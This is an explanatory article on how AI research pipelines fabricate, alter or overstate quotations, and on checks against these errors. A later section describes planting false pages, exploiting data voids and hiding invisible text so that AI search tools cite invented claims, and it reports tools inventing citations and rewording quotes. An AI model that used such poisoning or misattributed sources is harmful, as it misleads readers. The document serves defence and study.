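Writers who use AI tools by hand can end up with fabricated quotations, just as automated pipelines can. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, wrote a newsletter about journalism while he was a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis. The freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of its 53 posts, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), which was written by one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted. One post attributed quotations to eight commentators, academics and journalists, but van den Bos could not find those quotations anywhere.

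According to Euronews (2026), Vandermeersch used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise long reports and trusted the summaries. Mediahuis suspended him. His method resembles a pipeline in which the page reader summarises each page in its own words. He could have caught the invented quotations by searching the reports for each one.

In the other case, AI altered quotations during editing. Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth came out in May 2026 with 26 faulty quotations, after five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes (Rosenbaum, 2026, *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). Rosenbaum says that the editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some errors that read well. He also says that AI "fixed" some quotations while he was using it to edit.

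A check at the research stage would miss any quotation altered afterwards. A pipeline should run the check again on the finished answer, after the last model that could have changed the text. This is easy for a pipeline because it already has the stored text of every page it quotes. It was harder for Rosenbaum, who had to text the journalist Kara Swisher to confirm the corrected version of one quotation.

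## Passing extracts from the page reader to the writer

After a program has checked the quotations, some pipelines send them directly to the writer. In others, further models first sort, summarise and edit the material, and any of these models can change its meaning.

### Collecting quotations while browsing

OpenAI built an early version of the direct route. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser. At each step the model saw the question, part of the current page and a summary of its progress, and replied with a command, such as to search, follow a link or scroll. One command was "Quote", followed by some text. If the browser found that text in the page, it saved the text with the page's title and the site's name.

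The model browsed until it stopped on its own or reached a limit on the number of commands or the total length of the quotations. It then received the question and its saved quotations, and wrote the answer from those.

The quotations were meant to help the people who rated answers for training, who would otherwise have had to research every claim themselves. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to answers written by people using the same browser. This result doesn't measure how much the quotations contributed, because both the model and the people collected them.

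The model could write things that were not in the passages it had quoted. For one published answer, about why people consider some words "bad", it saved five passages but cited only two, and the first two sentences of the answer had no citation.

### Whole pages, page readers or layers of notes

The simplest arrangement gives the writer the full text of every page. No other model can distort the material on the way, and the writer sees each sentence in context. This works for a few short pages, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits of 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, while a single web page can easily exceed 64,000 and may exceed a million. Many agents cut long pages short, which can remove the passage they need.

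A page reader gets around the limit by condensing each page first. NestBrowse, built by Li, Wu and colleagues, splits a page into segments and reads each one with a stated goal. It collects anything relevant to that goal, discards the rest, and returns only what it collected. This covers the whole page, however long it is. But as with chunking, a segment can look irrelevant once it is cut off from the sentence before it.

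Page readers also save money, because a small model can do most of the reading, but they add a second model to run and maintain. In Dai, Lu and colleagues' *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), the agent summarises each page itself, which gave more accurate answers than separate summarising models did but took moderately longer.

In the largest systems, a lead model divides the question among several note-takers, which search in parallel, each with its own context window. An editor then combines their notes into a report. This is faster than searching in sequence, but expensive. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic found that agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many.

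### A store of evidence linked to an outline

It is possible to search widely without passing all the evidence through every layer. Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *WebWeaver*, describe a system from Alibaba with two main agents, a planner and a writer, which share a store of evidence:

1. The planner searches, and a helper model picks promising results from their titles and previews.
2. For each chosen page, the helper writes a short summary for the planner. It also extracts evidence, such as quotations and figures, which goes into the store under a number.
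3. The planner drafts an outline and lists the relevant evidence numbers under each heading. It then searches for whatever is missing and revises the outline.
4. The writer takes one section at a time. It fetches only the evidence listed for that section, writes the text, and clears the evidence from its context before moving on.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the main model, an average report drew on 112 pages. Chen and colleagues measured roughly 8,000 tokens per cleaned page, so the full texts would come to about 900,000 tokens. The store held 67,000 tokens, or about 600 per page, and the planner's summaries came to another 15,000.

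Li, Guan and colleagues also tried giving the writer the whole store at once. Citation accuracy (how often the cited page supports the statement) was 86.7% with the whole store and 93.4% when the writer fetched evidence section by section. The evidence was the same in both cases, so showing the writer less at a time seems to help.

The arrangement doesn't work well with every model. With a small Qwen model in place of Claude, citation accuracy was only 25%. It rose to 86% after the researchers trained the small model on about 3,000 examples of the system's own runs.

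The writer can also add things that aren't in the store. In a sample report on Parkinson's disease, the writer marks the words "Loss of sense of smell (anosmia)" as coming from a source, then adds outside the marked words that this occurs in about 90% of patients. The figure may well be right, but the citation doesn't cover it, and few readers would notice where the marked text ends.

### How errors build up

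Small chances of error compound, as in the earlier example of repeated rewriting. If each hand-over from one model to the next preserves a statement's meaning with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, the probability of surviving *n* hand-overs is 0.95ⁿ:

| Hand-overs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that survive | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

An answer with 20 statements, each of which had been through four hand-overs, would be entirely intact less than 2% of the time.

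Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but this has a limited effect on the average share of statements that survive. If each of the four hand-overs would alter 5% of the original statements, between 80% and 95% survive intact, depending on whether each hand-over alters a different 5% or all four alter the same 5%. Hedges, dates and negations are probably easy to get wrong at every stage, so the true figure should be somewhere in between, and the 81% that assumes independence is close to the pessimistic end.

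### Repeated rewriting in practice

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage builds up when models repeatedly edit the same document. It uses pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program can measure the damage by comparing the result with the original.

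The researchers had 19 models each make 20 edits to documents, including recipes, subtitles and computer code, from 52 fields of work. The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content, and all 19 lost an average of 50%. The last column of the table is a calculation of what would remain if every pair of edits did the same proportional damage as the first.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 4 | After 20 | After 20, if damage compounded steadily |
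|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 93.5% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The damage did accumulate, but more slowly than the simple formula predicts, perhaps because the most fragile parts of a document break first.

The loss was also very uneven. About 80% of it came from occasional failures in which a single pair of edits lowered the score by at least 10 points. About half of Claude's runs had no such failure in 20 edits. In a research pipeline, this would mean that most hand-overs do little harm and a few ruin a whole set of notes, so a developer who tests only a few runs could easily miss the problem.

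Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it. Altered content is arguably worse in a pipeline, because later stages get no sign that it was changed. Long documents were damaged much more than short ones. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000. Removing irrelevant background documents raised its score in the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. Both results are reasons to pass on short, relevant extracts.

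These figures can't be read directly as error rates for web search. The models had to restructure entire documents, which is harder than copying a fact into a note, and few pipelines rewrite anything 20 times. The scores after four edits are more relevant, since four is closer to the number of hand-overs in a real system. Newer models probably do better, since OpenAI's scores on this test rose from 15% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% for a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4.

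### Passing a reference instead of the text

A pipeline can avoid this drift by giving each quotation a number and storing where it came from. For the invented two-line page about Artemis II, whose stored text begins with a 34-character headline, the record could be:

```
number:     Q17
page:       P4  (saved with its address and time of fetching)
characters: 35 to 105
text:       The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once,
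            without entering orbit.
```

The models between the page reader and the writer then handle only "Q17". They can sort it, group it with other quotations or drop it, but they can't reword the quotation, because software inserts the text when the writer needs it. The wording is therefore still exact after four hand-overs. If the writer paraphrases the quotation, it is reworded once instead of four times, so in the example above, 95% of statements would survive instead of 81%.

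The quotation's position is useful even though the record already contains the text, because a later stage can use it to fetch the neighbouring sentences and find out which spacecraft the quotation is about. It also shows which occurrence the page reader quoted if the same words appear twice on the page.

However, the reference doesn't stop quotations from getting lost. If each of four stages keeps a useful quotation with probability 0.95, about 19% still go missing, as in the earlier calculation, though the ones that arrive are unaltered. The reference also doesn't help if the page reader chose a misleading passage, or if a note-taker writes a summary next to the quotation and the writer relies on the summary.

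### Finding the stage at fault

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the source of errors in three systems that pass along notes: Nvidia's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these were the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, a set of difficult research questions. All three have page readers (the researchers call them searchers), note-takers and an editor that produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a model that drafts the report chapter by chapter.

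The researchers compared each stage's output with the input that stage received, rather than comparing the finished report with the web pages it cites. If a note-taker repeated a false statement from a page reader, the error counted only against the page reader.

For each sentence that needs a source, a language model, GPT-5 mini, goes through up to four tests:

1. It copies out every passage in the stage's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
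2. It sets aside the passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the stage relied on uncited material.
3. It looks for citations on the sentence itself. If there are none, the stage dropped them.
4. It keeps only the passages whose citations also appear on the sentence. If these don't support it, the citations are insufficient.

A program rejects any passage from the first test that doesn't occur word for word in the input, so the judge itself depends on verbatim quotation.

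A simpler test applies to snippets copied from a page. It checks whether the page supports the whole snippet, which catches snippets whose meaning changed when they were taken out of context.

The researchers ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences or snippets per stage for each question, for a total of 110 to 200 per stage. The table shows the share of these that contained a mistake.

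| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets copied from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several search results | 62.0% | – | – |
| Note-takers' notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Draft chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

AI-Q's results appear to strongly favour copying, with mistakes in 3.8% of snippets and 70.8% of sentences in notes. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a snippet can fail only one test, while a sentence in a note can fail any of four. But 79% of the mistakes in the notes were hallucinations, so about 56% of the sentences contained something the input didn't support. The notes also came from a much smaller model than the one that wrote AI-Q's final report.

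In MS-Agent's results, by contrast, single-page summaries that a model wrote in new words had fewer mistakes than copied snippets. One of 110 summaries had a mistake (0.9%), compared with seven of 110 snippets. These samples are small, and some of the summaries were really copies, because MS-Agent passes very short pages through unchanged. Even so, GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, condensed single pages almost without error.

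Handling one page at a time may therefore matter as much as copying the wording. TrajectoryKit provides the cleanest comparison because it uses the same small model throughout. The model made mistakes in 14.9% of its single-page summaries and 50% of its notes, which combine several pages. A developer who wants readable summaries could reasonably have a page reader write one for each page, as long as no later stage merges them into new notes.

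The judge is also fallible, and agreed with human annotators on only 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. Its errors can't explain the large gap between AI-Q's snippets and notes, but they could easily explain the smaller one between MS-Agent's snippets and summaries.

### How mistakes reach the final report

Hirsch and colleagues then worked backwards from faulty sentences in the final reports. If the last stage passed the tests, they moved to the stage that had supplied the supporting passage, and continued until they found a mistake or reached the original page.

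In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors were traced to the editor and 14.8% to the note-takers, even though the notes were far less reliable than the report. One reason is that many notes never get into the report. Another is that the method works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a note-taker invents a fact and the editor repeats it without a citation, the error is attributed only to the editor. The 14.8% therefore probably understates the harm the notes do.

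About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the system's internal note numbers, which mean nothing to a reader. A record like Q17 would prevent this, because software could replace the number with the page's address.

Three cases from AI-Q show how an error travels:

- A search summary stated that a new US Space Force office would feed tracking data into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained this. A note-taker repeated it with links to real articles, and the editor did the same.
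- A note-taker invented a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud software, complete with commands, and cited the official documentation. The editor reduced it to a vague remark about "managed capabilities", which made the invention harder to spot.
- A note-taker had figures for how much pension funds invest in infrastructure, but cited an OECD report that didn't support them. The editor copied the figures and the citation faithfully.

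Exact copying by the editor would not have prevented any of these. The quotation has to come from the page itself, and every later stage has to preserve its link to that page.

### Replacing notes with snippets

The researchers tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they removed the text of the notes and gave the editor only the snippets from the pages the notes cited. In the other, they kept the notes and added one sentence to the editor's instructions, telling it "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations". The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much each average would typically vary between samples of questions.

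| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% ± 3.9 | 87.6% ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% ± 4.1 | 94.1% ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| One added sentence | 69.6% ± 3.2 | 91.0% ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The evidence for the gains in recall, which Hirsch and colleagues call substantial, is weak. If we treat the versions as separate samples, the 5.2-point difference between the original and the snippets has a standard error of about 5.7, so it could easily be due to chance. The 6.5-point gain in precision is more convincing, at 1.8 times its standard error. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result.

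The one-sentence instruction did about as well on recall for almost no effort. It seems to have worked mainly by getting the editor to cite what it used, since sentences that had lost their citations fell from 48% to 13% of the editor's errors. Snippets may give higher precision, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The researchers tested the two changes separately, so we don't know whether combining them would improve results further.

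Report quality hardly changed when the editor didn't have the notes, which suggests that the note-takers helped mainly by finding and choosing pages, and that their prose added little. In a quotation pipeline, note-takers could still find and choose pages but return only a list of quotation numbers, grouped by the point they bear on.

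## Errors that a matching quotation does not catch

A statement can be false or unsupported even when its quotation exactly matches the stored text and reaches the writer unaltered. The writer may claim more than the quotation supports, the page reader may have left out surrounding words that change the quotation's meaning, or the page itself may be wrong.

### Statements that say more than their quotations

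*Verifiable by Construction*, the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, measured how often writers go beyond what they quote. The researchers built a system that answers questions from four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions, each from one subsection, so the researchers knew the guidelines contained the answers. Some questions asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to explain a treatment to a patient.

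A language model chose the relevant sections for each question, and the researchers gave the same sections to 14 models. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and put a short, word-for-word quotation after every clinical statement. The answers then went through four steps:

1. A model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether a citation followed each one.
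3. A program looked for the quotation in the cited section, ignoring formatting differences and accepting marked omissions.
4. A model read the question, the statement and its matching quotations. It judged whether they supported all of the statement, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

The table gives results for eight of the models, as shares of all their clinical statements. The last column adds the results of a later search for better quotations, described below.

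| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quotation | Full support | Full support after a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
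| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched their sources, but they fully supported only 244 of its 658 statements (37%). Gemini 3.8 Flash also had a 100% match rate, but its rate of full support was about twice as high, a difference that comparing match rates alone would have missed.

Across all 14 models, 7,049 statements had at least one matching quotation. The quotations fully supported 55% of these statements, partly supported 43%, gave no support to fewer than 2%, and contradicted two statements. The quotation is therefore nearly always about the right subject, so it is easy to overlook the part of a statement that it does not support.

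### Four kinds of overstatement

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended discussing aspirin with a pregnant patient to lower her chance of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. It gave the dose as 81 mg a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The accompanying quotation mentions the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks, so a nurse could not use it to check when treatment should start.

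Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition and sort the other shortfalls into three kinds of exaggeration. The shares in the table are for all 14 models combined, and the last three examples are invented.

| Type | The quotation | The statement | Share of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Recommends aspirin at 81 mg a day | Adds that it should start at 12 weeks | 87% |
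| Inflated strength | Doctors "may consider" a drug | Doctors should prescribe it | 9% |
| Inflated scope | Adults with diabetes should take a drug | All adults should take it | 4% |
| Association turned into cause | People who sleep badly more often have high blood pressure | Bad sleep causes high blood pressure | 0.4% |

The judge counted any statement that both exaggerated one point and added another as an exaggeration, so the large share of additions includes few exaggerations. Exaggerations are arguably worse than additions, which may well be true, because an exaggeration changes what the source recommends while keeping most of its words.

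Among statements with a matching quotation, the quotations fully supported about 38% of Claude Opus 5's sentences and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Opus 5 wrote more long sentences, which are harder to support because they make more points, but this accounts for little of the gap. With the same mix of short and long sentences as GPT-5.4, its rate would have risen to about 45%. The quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's sentences of under 25 words, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's, and 28% of its sentences of 35 words or more, compared with 72%.

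Opus 5 quoted about 1.2 characters for every character of its statements, roughly the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it didn't simply quote too little either. It seems to have chosen passages that matched the main point of a sentence but didn't cover the details.

### Evidence that the models had read but not quoted

The researchers then checked whether the guidelines contained the missing support. For each partly supported statement that added something unsupported, they gave a model the sections the writer had read and asked it to copy out passages supporting the statement. A program rejected any passage that didn't match the source. The search found support for 316 of 345 such statements by Claude Opus 5, raising the share of Claude Opus 5's statements that were fully supported from 37.1% to 85.1%.

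Most of the additions therefore seem to have come from the guidelines, and the models had quoted the wrong passage or too little of the right one. The 85.1% may be somewhat too high, because the same model found the new passages and decided whether they were sufficient.

The original instructions, which specified "a SHORT verbatim passage", caused part of the problem. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", the quotations became about 27% longer. Among statements with a matching quotation, the fully supported share rose for every model, by an average of 11 percentage points. Among all statements, the fully supported share rose from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5, but fell from 13.2% to 8.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, which attached fewer citations under the new instruction.

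Some of Opus 5's gain may be luck. In two repeat runs with the original instructions, it scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the gain over its average with those instructions is about 13 points instead of 17. That is still large for a one-line change to the prompt.

An unquoted detail is more worrying when the pipeline's writer sees only the quotations, because the writer can't have read it elsewhere on the page. The new search is still worth running, but it has to use the stored text. Finding a passage that supports the detail doesn't show that the writer got it from there.

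### Checking for entailment

The remedy for overstatement is an entailment check, which tests whether the quotation entails the statement. One text entails another if someone who accepts the first, and uses no other knowledge of the subject, would conclude that the second is true. "Artemis II will carry four astronauts" entails "Artemis II will carry a crew", but the reverse isn't true, so a quotation that mentions only a crew doesn't support a statement that there will be four astronauts.

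The check belongs after the writer, because the statement doesn't exist until then. A model receives the statement and its quotations and says whether they entail all of it. It helps to split the statement into points first. The aspirin sentence makes four:

- The patient should hear about aspirin.
- The dose is 81 mg a day.
- Treatment starts at 12 weeks.
- The aim is to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia.

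Only the third fails. The pipeline can then search the stored text for a passage about timing and add it if there is one. Otherwise, it can delete "started from 12 weeks' gestation" and check the shorter sentence again.

The judge that Hirsch and colleagues built to trace errors uses a similar loop. If its evidence isn't verbatim or doesn't entail the sentence, it tries again with feedback, and after too many failures the researchers leave the case out of their results. A pipeline should likewise drop a statement that keeps failing these checks.

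In the clinical study, the judge agreed with two of the study's authors about as often as they agreed with each other. The two labelled 70 statements without seeing the judge's verdicts. One agreed with the judge on 91% of the statements and the other on 89%, and they agreed with each other on 91%.

The judge's mistakes were mostly on the strict side. Both annotators agreed with all 30 of the "fully supported" verdicts they checked. Of the 30 statements the judge had rated partly supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other considered five. If the judge was equally strict with Claude Opus 5's partly supported statements, that model's true rate of fully supported statements would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37%. The annotators found no errors in the "fully supported" verdicts, but the sample was small enough that the true error rate for those verdicts could still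 be as high as about 10%.

The results also depend on which model is the judge. When GPT-5 mini judged the same answers, the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 hardly changed. Grok 4.3 was stricter. Among statements with a matching quotation, it lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 77% to 64% and Opus 5's from 38% to 30%. All three judges found a large gap between the two models, but a developer who requires, for example, 90% full support will get very different results depending on the judge.

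A judge may also pass a statement based on its training data rather than the quotation. The clinical judge's instructions forbid this, but a model may not follow them. Checking also takes at least one extra model call per statement, and the researchers used three and took the majority. An entailment check doesn't help if the quotation is misleading or the page is false, since the quoted words may still fully support the statement.

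### Quotations cut from their context

A passage can mislead even if nobody changes a word of it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The summaries came from 16 systems that only copied text. Human annotators compared each summary with its article and found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of them:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
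|---|---|
| A word such as "it" or "that" no longer has a clear meaning | 15.4% |
| A linking word such as "but" has lost the sentence it refers to, or a fragment lacks the rest of its sentence | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |
| A word such as "it" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Two passages now seem to have a connection that they lack in the article | 1.1% |

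One article reported that most people who try to climb Everest fail, then described the rubbish that climbers leave behind, and continued with "That's why" an Indian army team was going up to collect some of it. A summary kept the first and last points but left out the description of the rubbish, so readers would think the team was going because most climbers fail. Another summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the top.

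These errors come from combining several passages, but a single quotation can also mislead by omitting a qualification. Suppose an article contains the sentence "If the last fuelling test succeeds, the spacecraft will launch in April." A page reader could quote "the spacecraft will launch in April", which matches the text exactly but presents a conditional plan as a firm one. Quoting the whole sentence would prevent this, but even a whole sentence can mislead without the one that follows it. If an article reads "Early reports said the spacecraft would orbit the Moon. They were wrong", quoting only the first sentence would leave out the correction.

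Selection can also mislead in subtler ways. Two annotators objected to a summary of an eating-contest story because readers could wrongly conclude that football players and professional wrestlers had won the contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak.

In most of the faulty summaries behind the 30% figure, the copied text was unclear or incomplete but not false. At most about 5% of all the summaries contained a wrong reference or a false connection, the errors that lead to claims not found in the article. Zhang, Wan and Bansal cite an earlier study in which about 30% of reworded summaries of similar articles contained such claims, so copying probably prevented most outright errors even then. The systems are also old, and the research agents that Hirsch and colleagues tested lost necessary context in only 4% to 6% of snippets.

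The simplest system, which took the first three sentences of each article, had the fewest problems. Opening sentences need little context and stay next to each other in the summary. A page reader can't take only the opening sentences, because the answer to a specific question is often in the middle of a page. The system with the most problems selected pieces smaller than a sentence, which is another reason to quote whole sentences.

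### Adding the surrounding sentences

A page reader can prevent many of these errors by including the preceding sentence when a passage starts with "it", "but" or "that's why". Alternatively, the pipeline can fetch that sentence later from the stored text. The pipeline can also run the entailment check twice, once with the quotation alone and once with its whole paragraph. If the verdict changes, the quotation needs more context.

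Checking only the quotation would miss many problems. For example, a page might say, "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The extract "He eats an apple" passes a formal entailment check against the page because "he" could refer to John, but a reader who has just read about Jack will think Jack eats the apple.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared five existing automatic scores with the number of problems that people had found. The best score correlated only moderately with that number (r = 0.37), and the two based on entailment had correlations of 0.11 or less. A new score designed to detect stranded pronouns, linking words and changes of tone reached 0.54. Current language models would probably do better than these older scores, but only if they are given the surrounding text.

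A program could also replace a pronoun such as "it" with the name the pronoun stands for. The researchers tried something similar on 28 wrong references and fixed 16 of them. A wrong name would be worse than a vague pronoun, and the changed passage would no longer be verbatim unless the program put the name in square brackets. Showing the previous sentence seems safer.

Including a fixed number of sentences around a quotation is not always enough to catch an error, because the relevant context may be elsewhere in the document. A news site may put a correction at the bottom of the article, and a study may define "patients" on its first page as men over 60.

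### False, outdated and planted pages

A quotation can match its source exactly and still be false, because the page may contain an honest mistake or may have been right only when it was written. For example, a hypothetical 2023 article that says "Artemis II will launch next year" would still match its stored text in 2026, and it would still entail the statement that the launch will be in 2024. It would pass both the matching and entailment checks because neither check uses the date. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a quotation can fully support a statement even though the guideline it comes from is out of date.

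The pipeline should therefore save each page's publication date and fetch time, and give both to the writer. But many pages have no date, and some sites update the date without changing the text.

People also publish false pages on purpose. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested how easily such pages get into AI answers. They invented a concept, an opinion and a product, and in April 2026 published articles about each on nine public platforms that AI search tools often cite. They then asked ten AI search tools about all three every day.

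Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that eight of the ten tools had cited the articles about the made-up concept within a week, and that four of those eight were tools for the English-language web. After first citing the articles, these tools cited them in 63% of their answers about the concept, and 32% of the answers repeated an invented phrase or figure.

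Far fewer tools cited the other topics, only three for each. Existing web pages may have crowded out the planted opinion, but that can't fully explain the result for the product, which was as new to the web as the concept. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including products, foods and places, at least one tool cited or repeated the planted material for nine of them.

The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days. Doubao, a Chinese assistant, was still citing the deleted articles about the concept when the test ended four days later.

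Planted pages are most effective when there is little else to find, a situation researchers call a data void. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether "Ulvexa", an invented supplement, is safe for children. The only pages about Ulvexa come from whoever made up the name.

The researchers published one page on each of 56 such topics and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in excited, neutral and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 responses. Pages on new sites that the researchers hadn't submitted to search engines never appeared. Excluding those pages, the share was 42%. Stories tied to breaking news appeared most often.

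In January 2026, as a test, the search consultant Lily Ray published an AI-generated blog post about a Google update that never happened. According to the post, Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Ray reports in Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews presented the story as fact within 24 hours.

A page can also contain text that visitors don't see but a page-reading tool extracts. Verma and Yadav (2025) found in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* that such text can influence a model's summary of the page.

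### What a second source adds

The usual remedy for a false page is to require a second source. This works well only if the sources are independent. Let *p* be the chance that a page is wrong about a fact, and *c* the chance that the second page merely copies the first. Then the chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = c × p + (1 − c) × p²

If 10% of pages are wrong and no page copies another, two pages will both be wrong 1% of the time. If half of the second pages are copies of the first, both will be wrong 5.5% of the time, so checking a second page removes less than half of the errors. The rate at which independent pages agree on an error is, if anything, lower than 1%, because they would usually have to make the same mistake.

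Copies of a false claim are cheap to produce. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and within an hour an AI search tool had cited one of them and repeated some of the invented details. A pipeline that counted each website as a source would have found five for a technique that doesn't exist. This was one purchase from one company, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

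Copying also happens without payment. Ray deleted the blog post about the fake update partly because other sites had started to cover it.

A program can catch some copies by looking for long shared passages or preferring pages that name a different original source. But it can't easily recognise a false story that someone has rewritten 13 times. A better second source is one that outsiders can't edit, such as Google's list of updates or the guideline that a medical claim is based on.

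Even an official page doesn't help if the system ignores it. In December 2025 Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, reported a test using Xarumei, a fictional maker of luxury paperweights. Ahrefs published conflicting stories about Xarumei and put 56 questions to eight AI tools. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search*, almost all of the tools used made-up details from other sites, although an official FAQ explicitly denied them. The test is a little artificial, since the official page was also fictional. But a system that has found two contradictory pages should at least report the contradiction, which an entailment check between quotations from different pages could detect.

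Requiring two sources for everything would also remove many true statements. When a fact has only one real source, such as a new study or a company's announcement of its own prices, it seems better to keep the statement and warn the reader. Current systems rarely do. Guerra and colleagues found a warning or some hedging in only 27% of the responses that cited or used their planted pages. The share was 41% for sceptical questions and 16% for neutral ones, so the systems can evidently hedge but often don't unless the user expresses doubt first. A pipeline can use a program, rather than the model, to count the sites behind each statement and add a note such as "one source, published three days ago".

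## What quotation costs in completeness and readability

An answer made of quotations can pass every check and still serve its reader badly. It tends to be long, may give evidence without a conclusion, and leaves out anything that no page states in quotable form. Copying also takes tokens and time, and some AI companies tell their own products to quote very little.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, November 2024) provides the most detailed measurements of what readers lose when answers rely on quotation. It compares five kinds of answer, ranging from pure copying to free writing. Newer models would probably write more smoothly and cite more accurately than those it tested. The gaps between the five kinds should last longer than the scores, because the gaps come largely from the formats.

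### Five kinds of answer

Here, *u* is one statement in the answer, and *Q* is the quotations cited for it. The arrow ⇒ means "entails", and ⇔ means that each side entails the other, so both carry the same information. The examples all use one sentence from the invented news page: "The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit."

| Kind of answer | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
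| Extracts | *u* is itself a quotation | The sentence as it stands |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quotation word for word, in quotation marks | The spacecraft "will pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit". |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | The craft will go behind the Moon a single time and won't go into orbit. |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | The spacecraft won't orbit the Moon. |
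| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited part of *u*, and the rest may have no source | The spacecraft won't orbit the Moon, which saves fuel. |

An entailed statement may drop details or draw a conclusion, but it adds nothing that the quotations don't support. A pipeline whose writer phrases its own sentences from checked quotations is meant to produce entailed statements. "Abstractive" here covers only answers that may go beyond their sources, which is a narrower meaning than in the earlier contrast with extractive summaries.

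To keep the comparison fair, the researchers built the quoted, paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers from the same quotations. For each question, GPT-4 first wrote ten quoted answers from search snippets, and the researchers kept the one with the fewest words outside quotation marks. On average, 82% of the words were quoted, and each quotation was 14.5 words long. GPT-4 then revised that answer into the other three kinds without seeing the snippets again. The extracts were the snippets themselves, each about 1,000 characters long.

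Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered from memory and a Google tool looked for citations afterwards. The other was Google's Gemini app, with a feature that double-checks its answers against search results.

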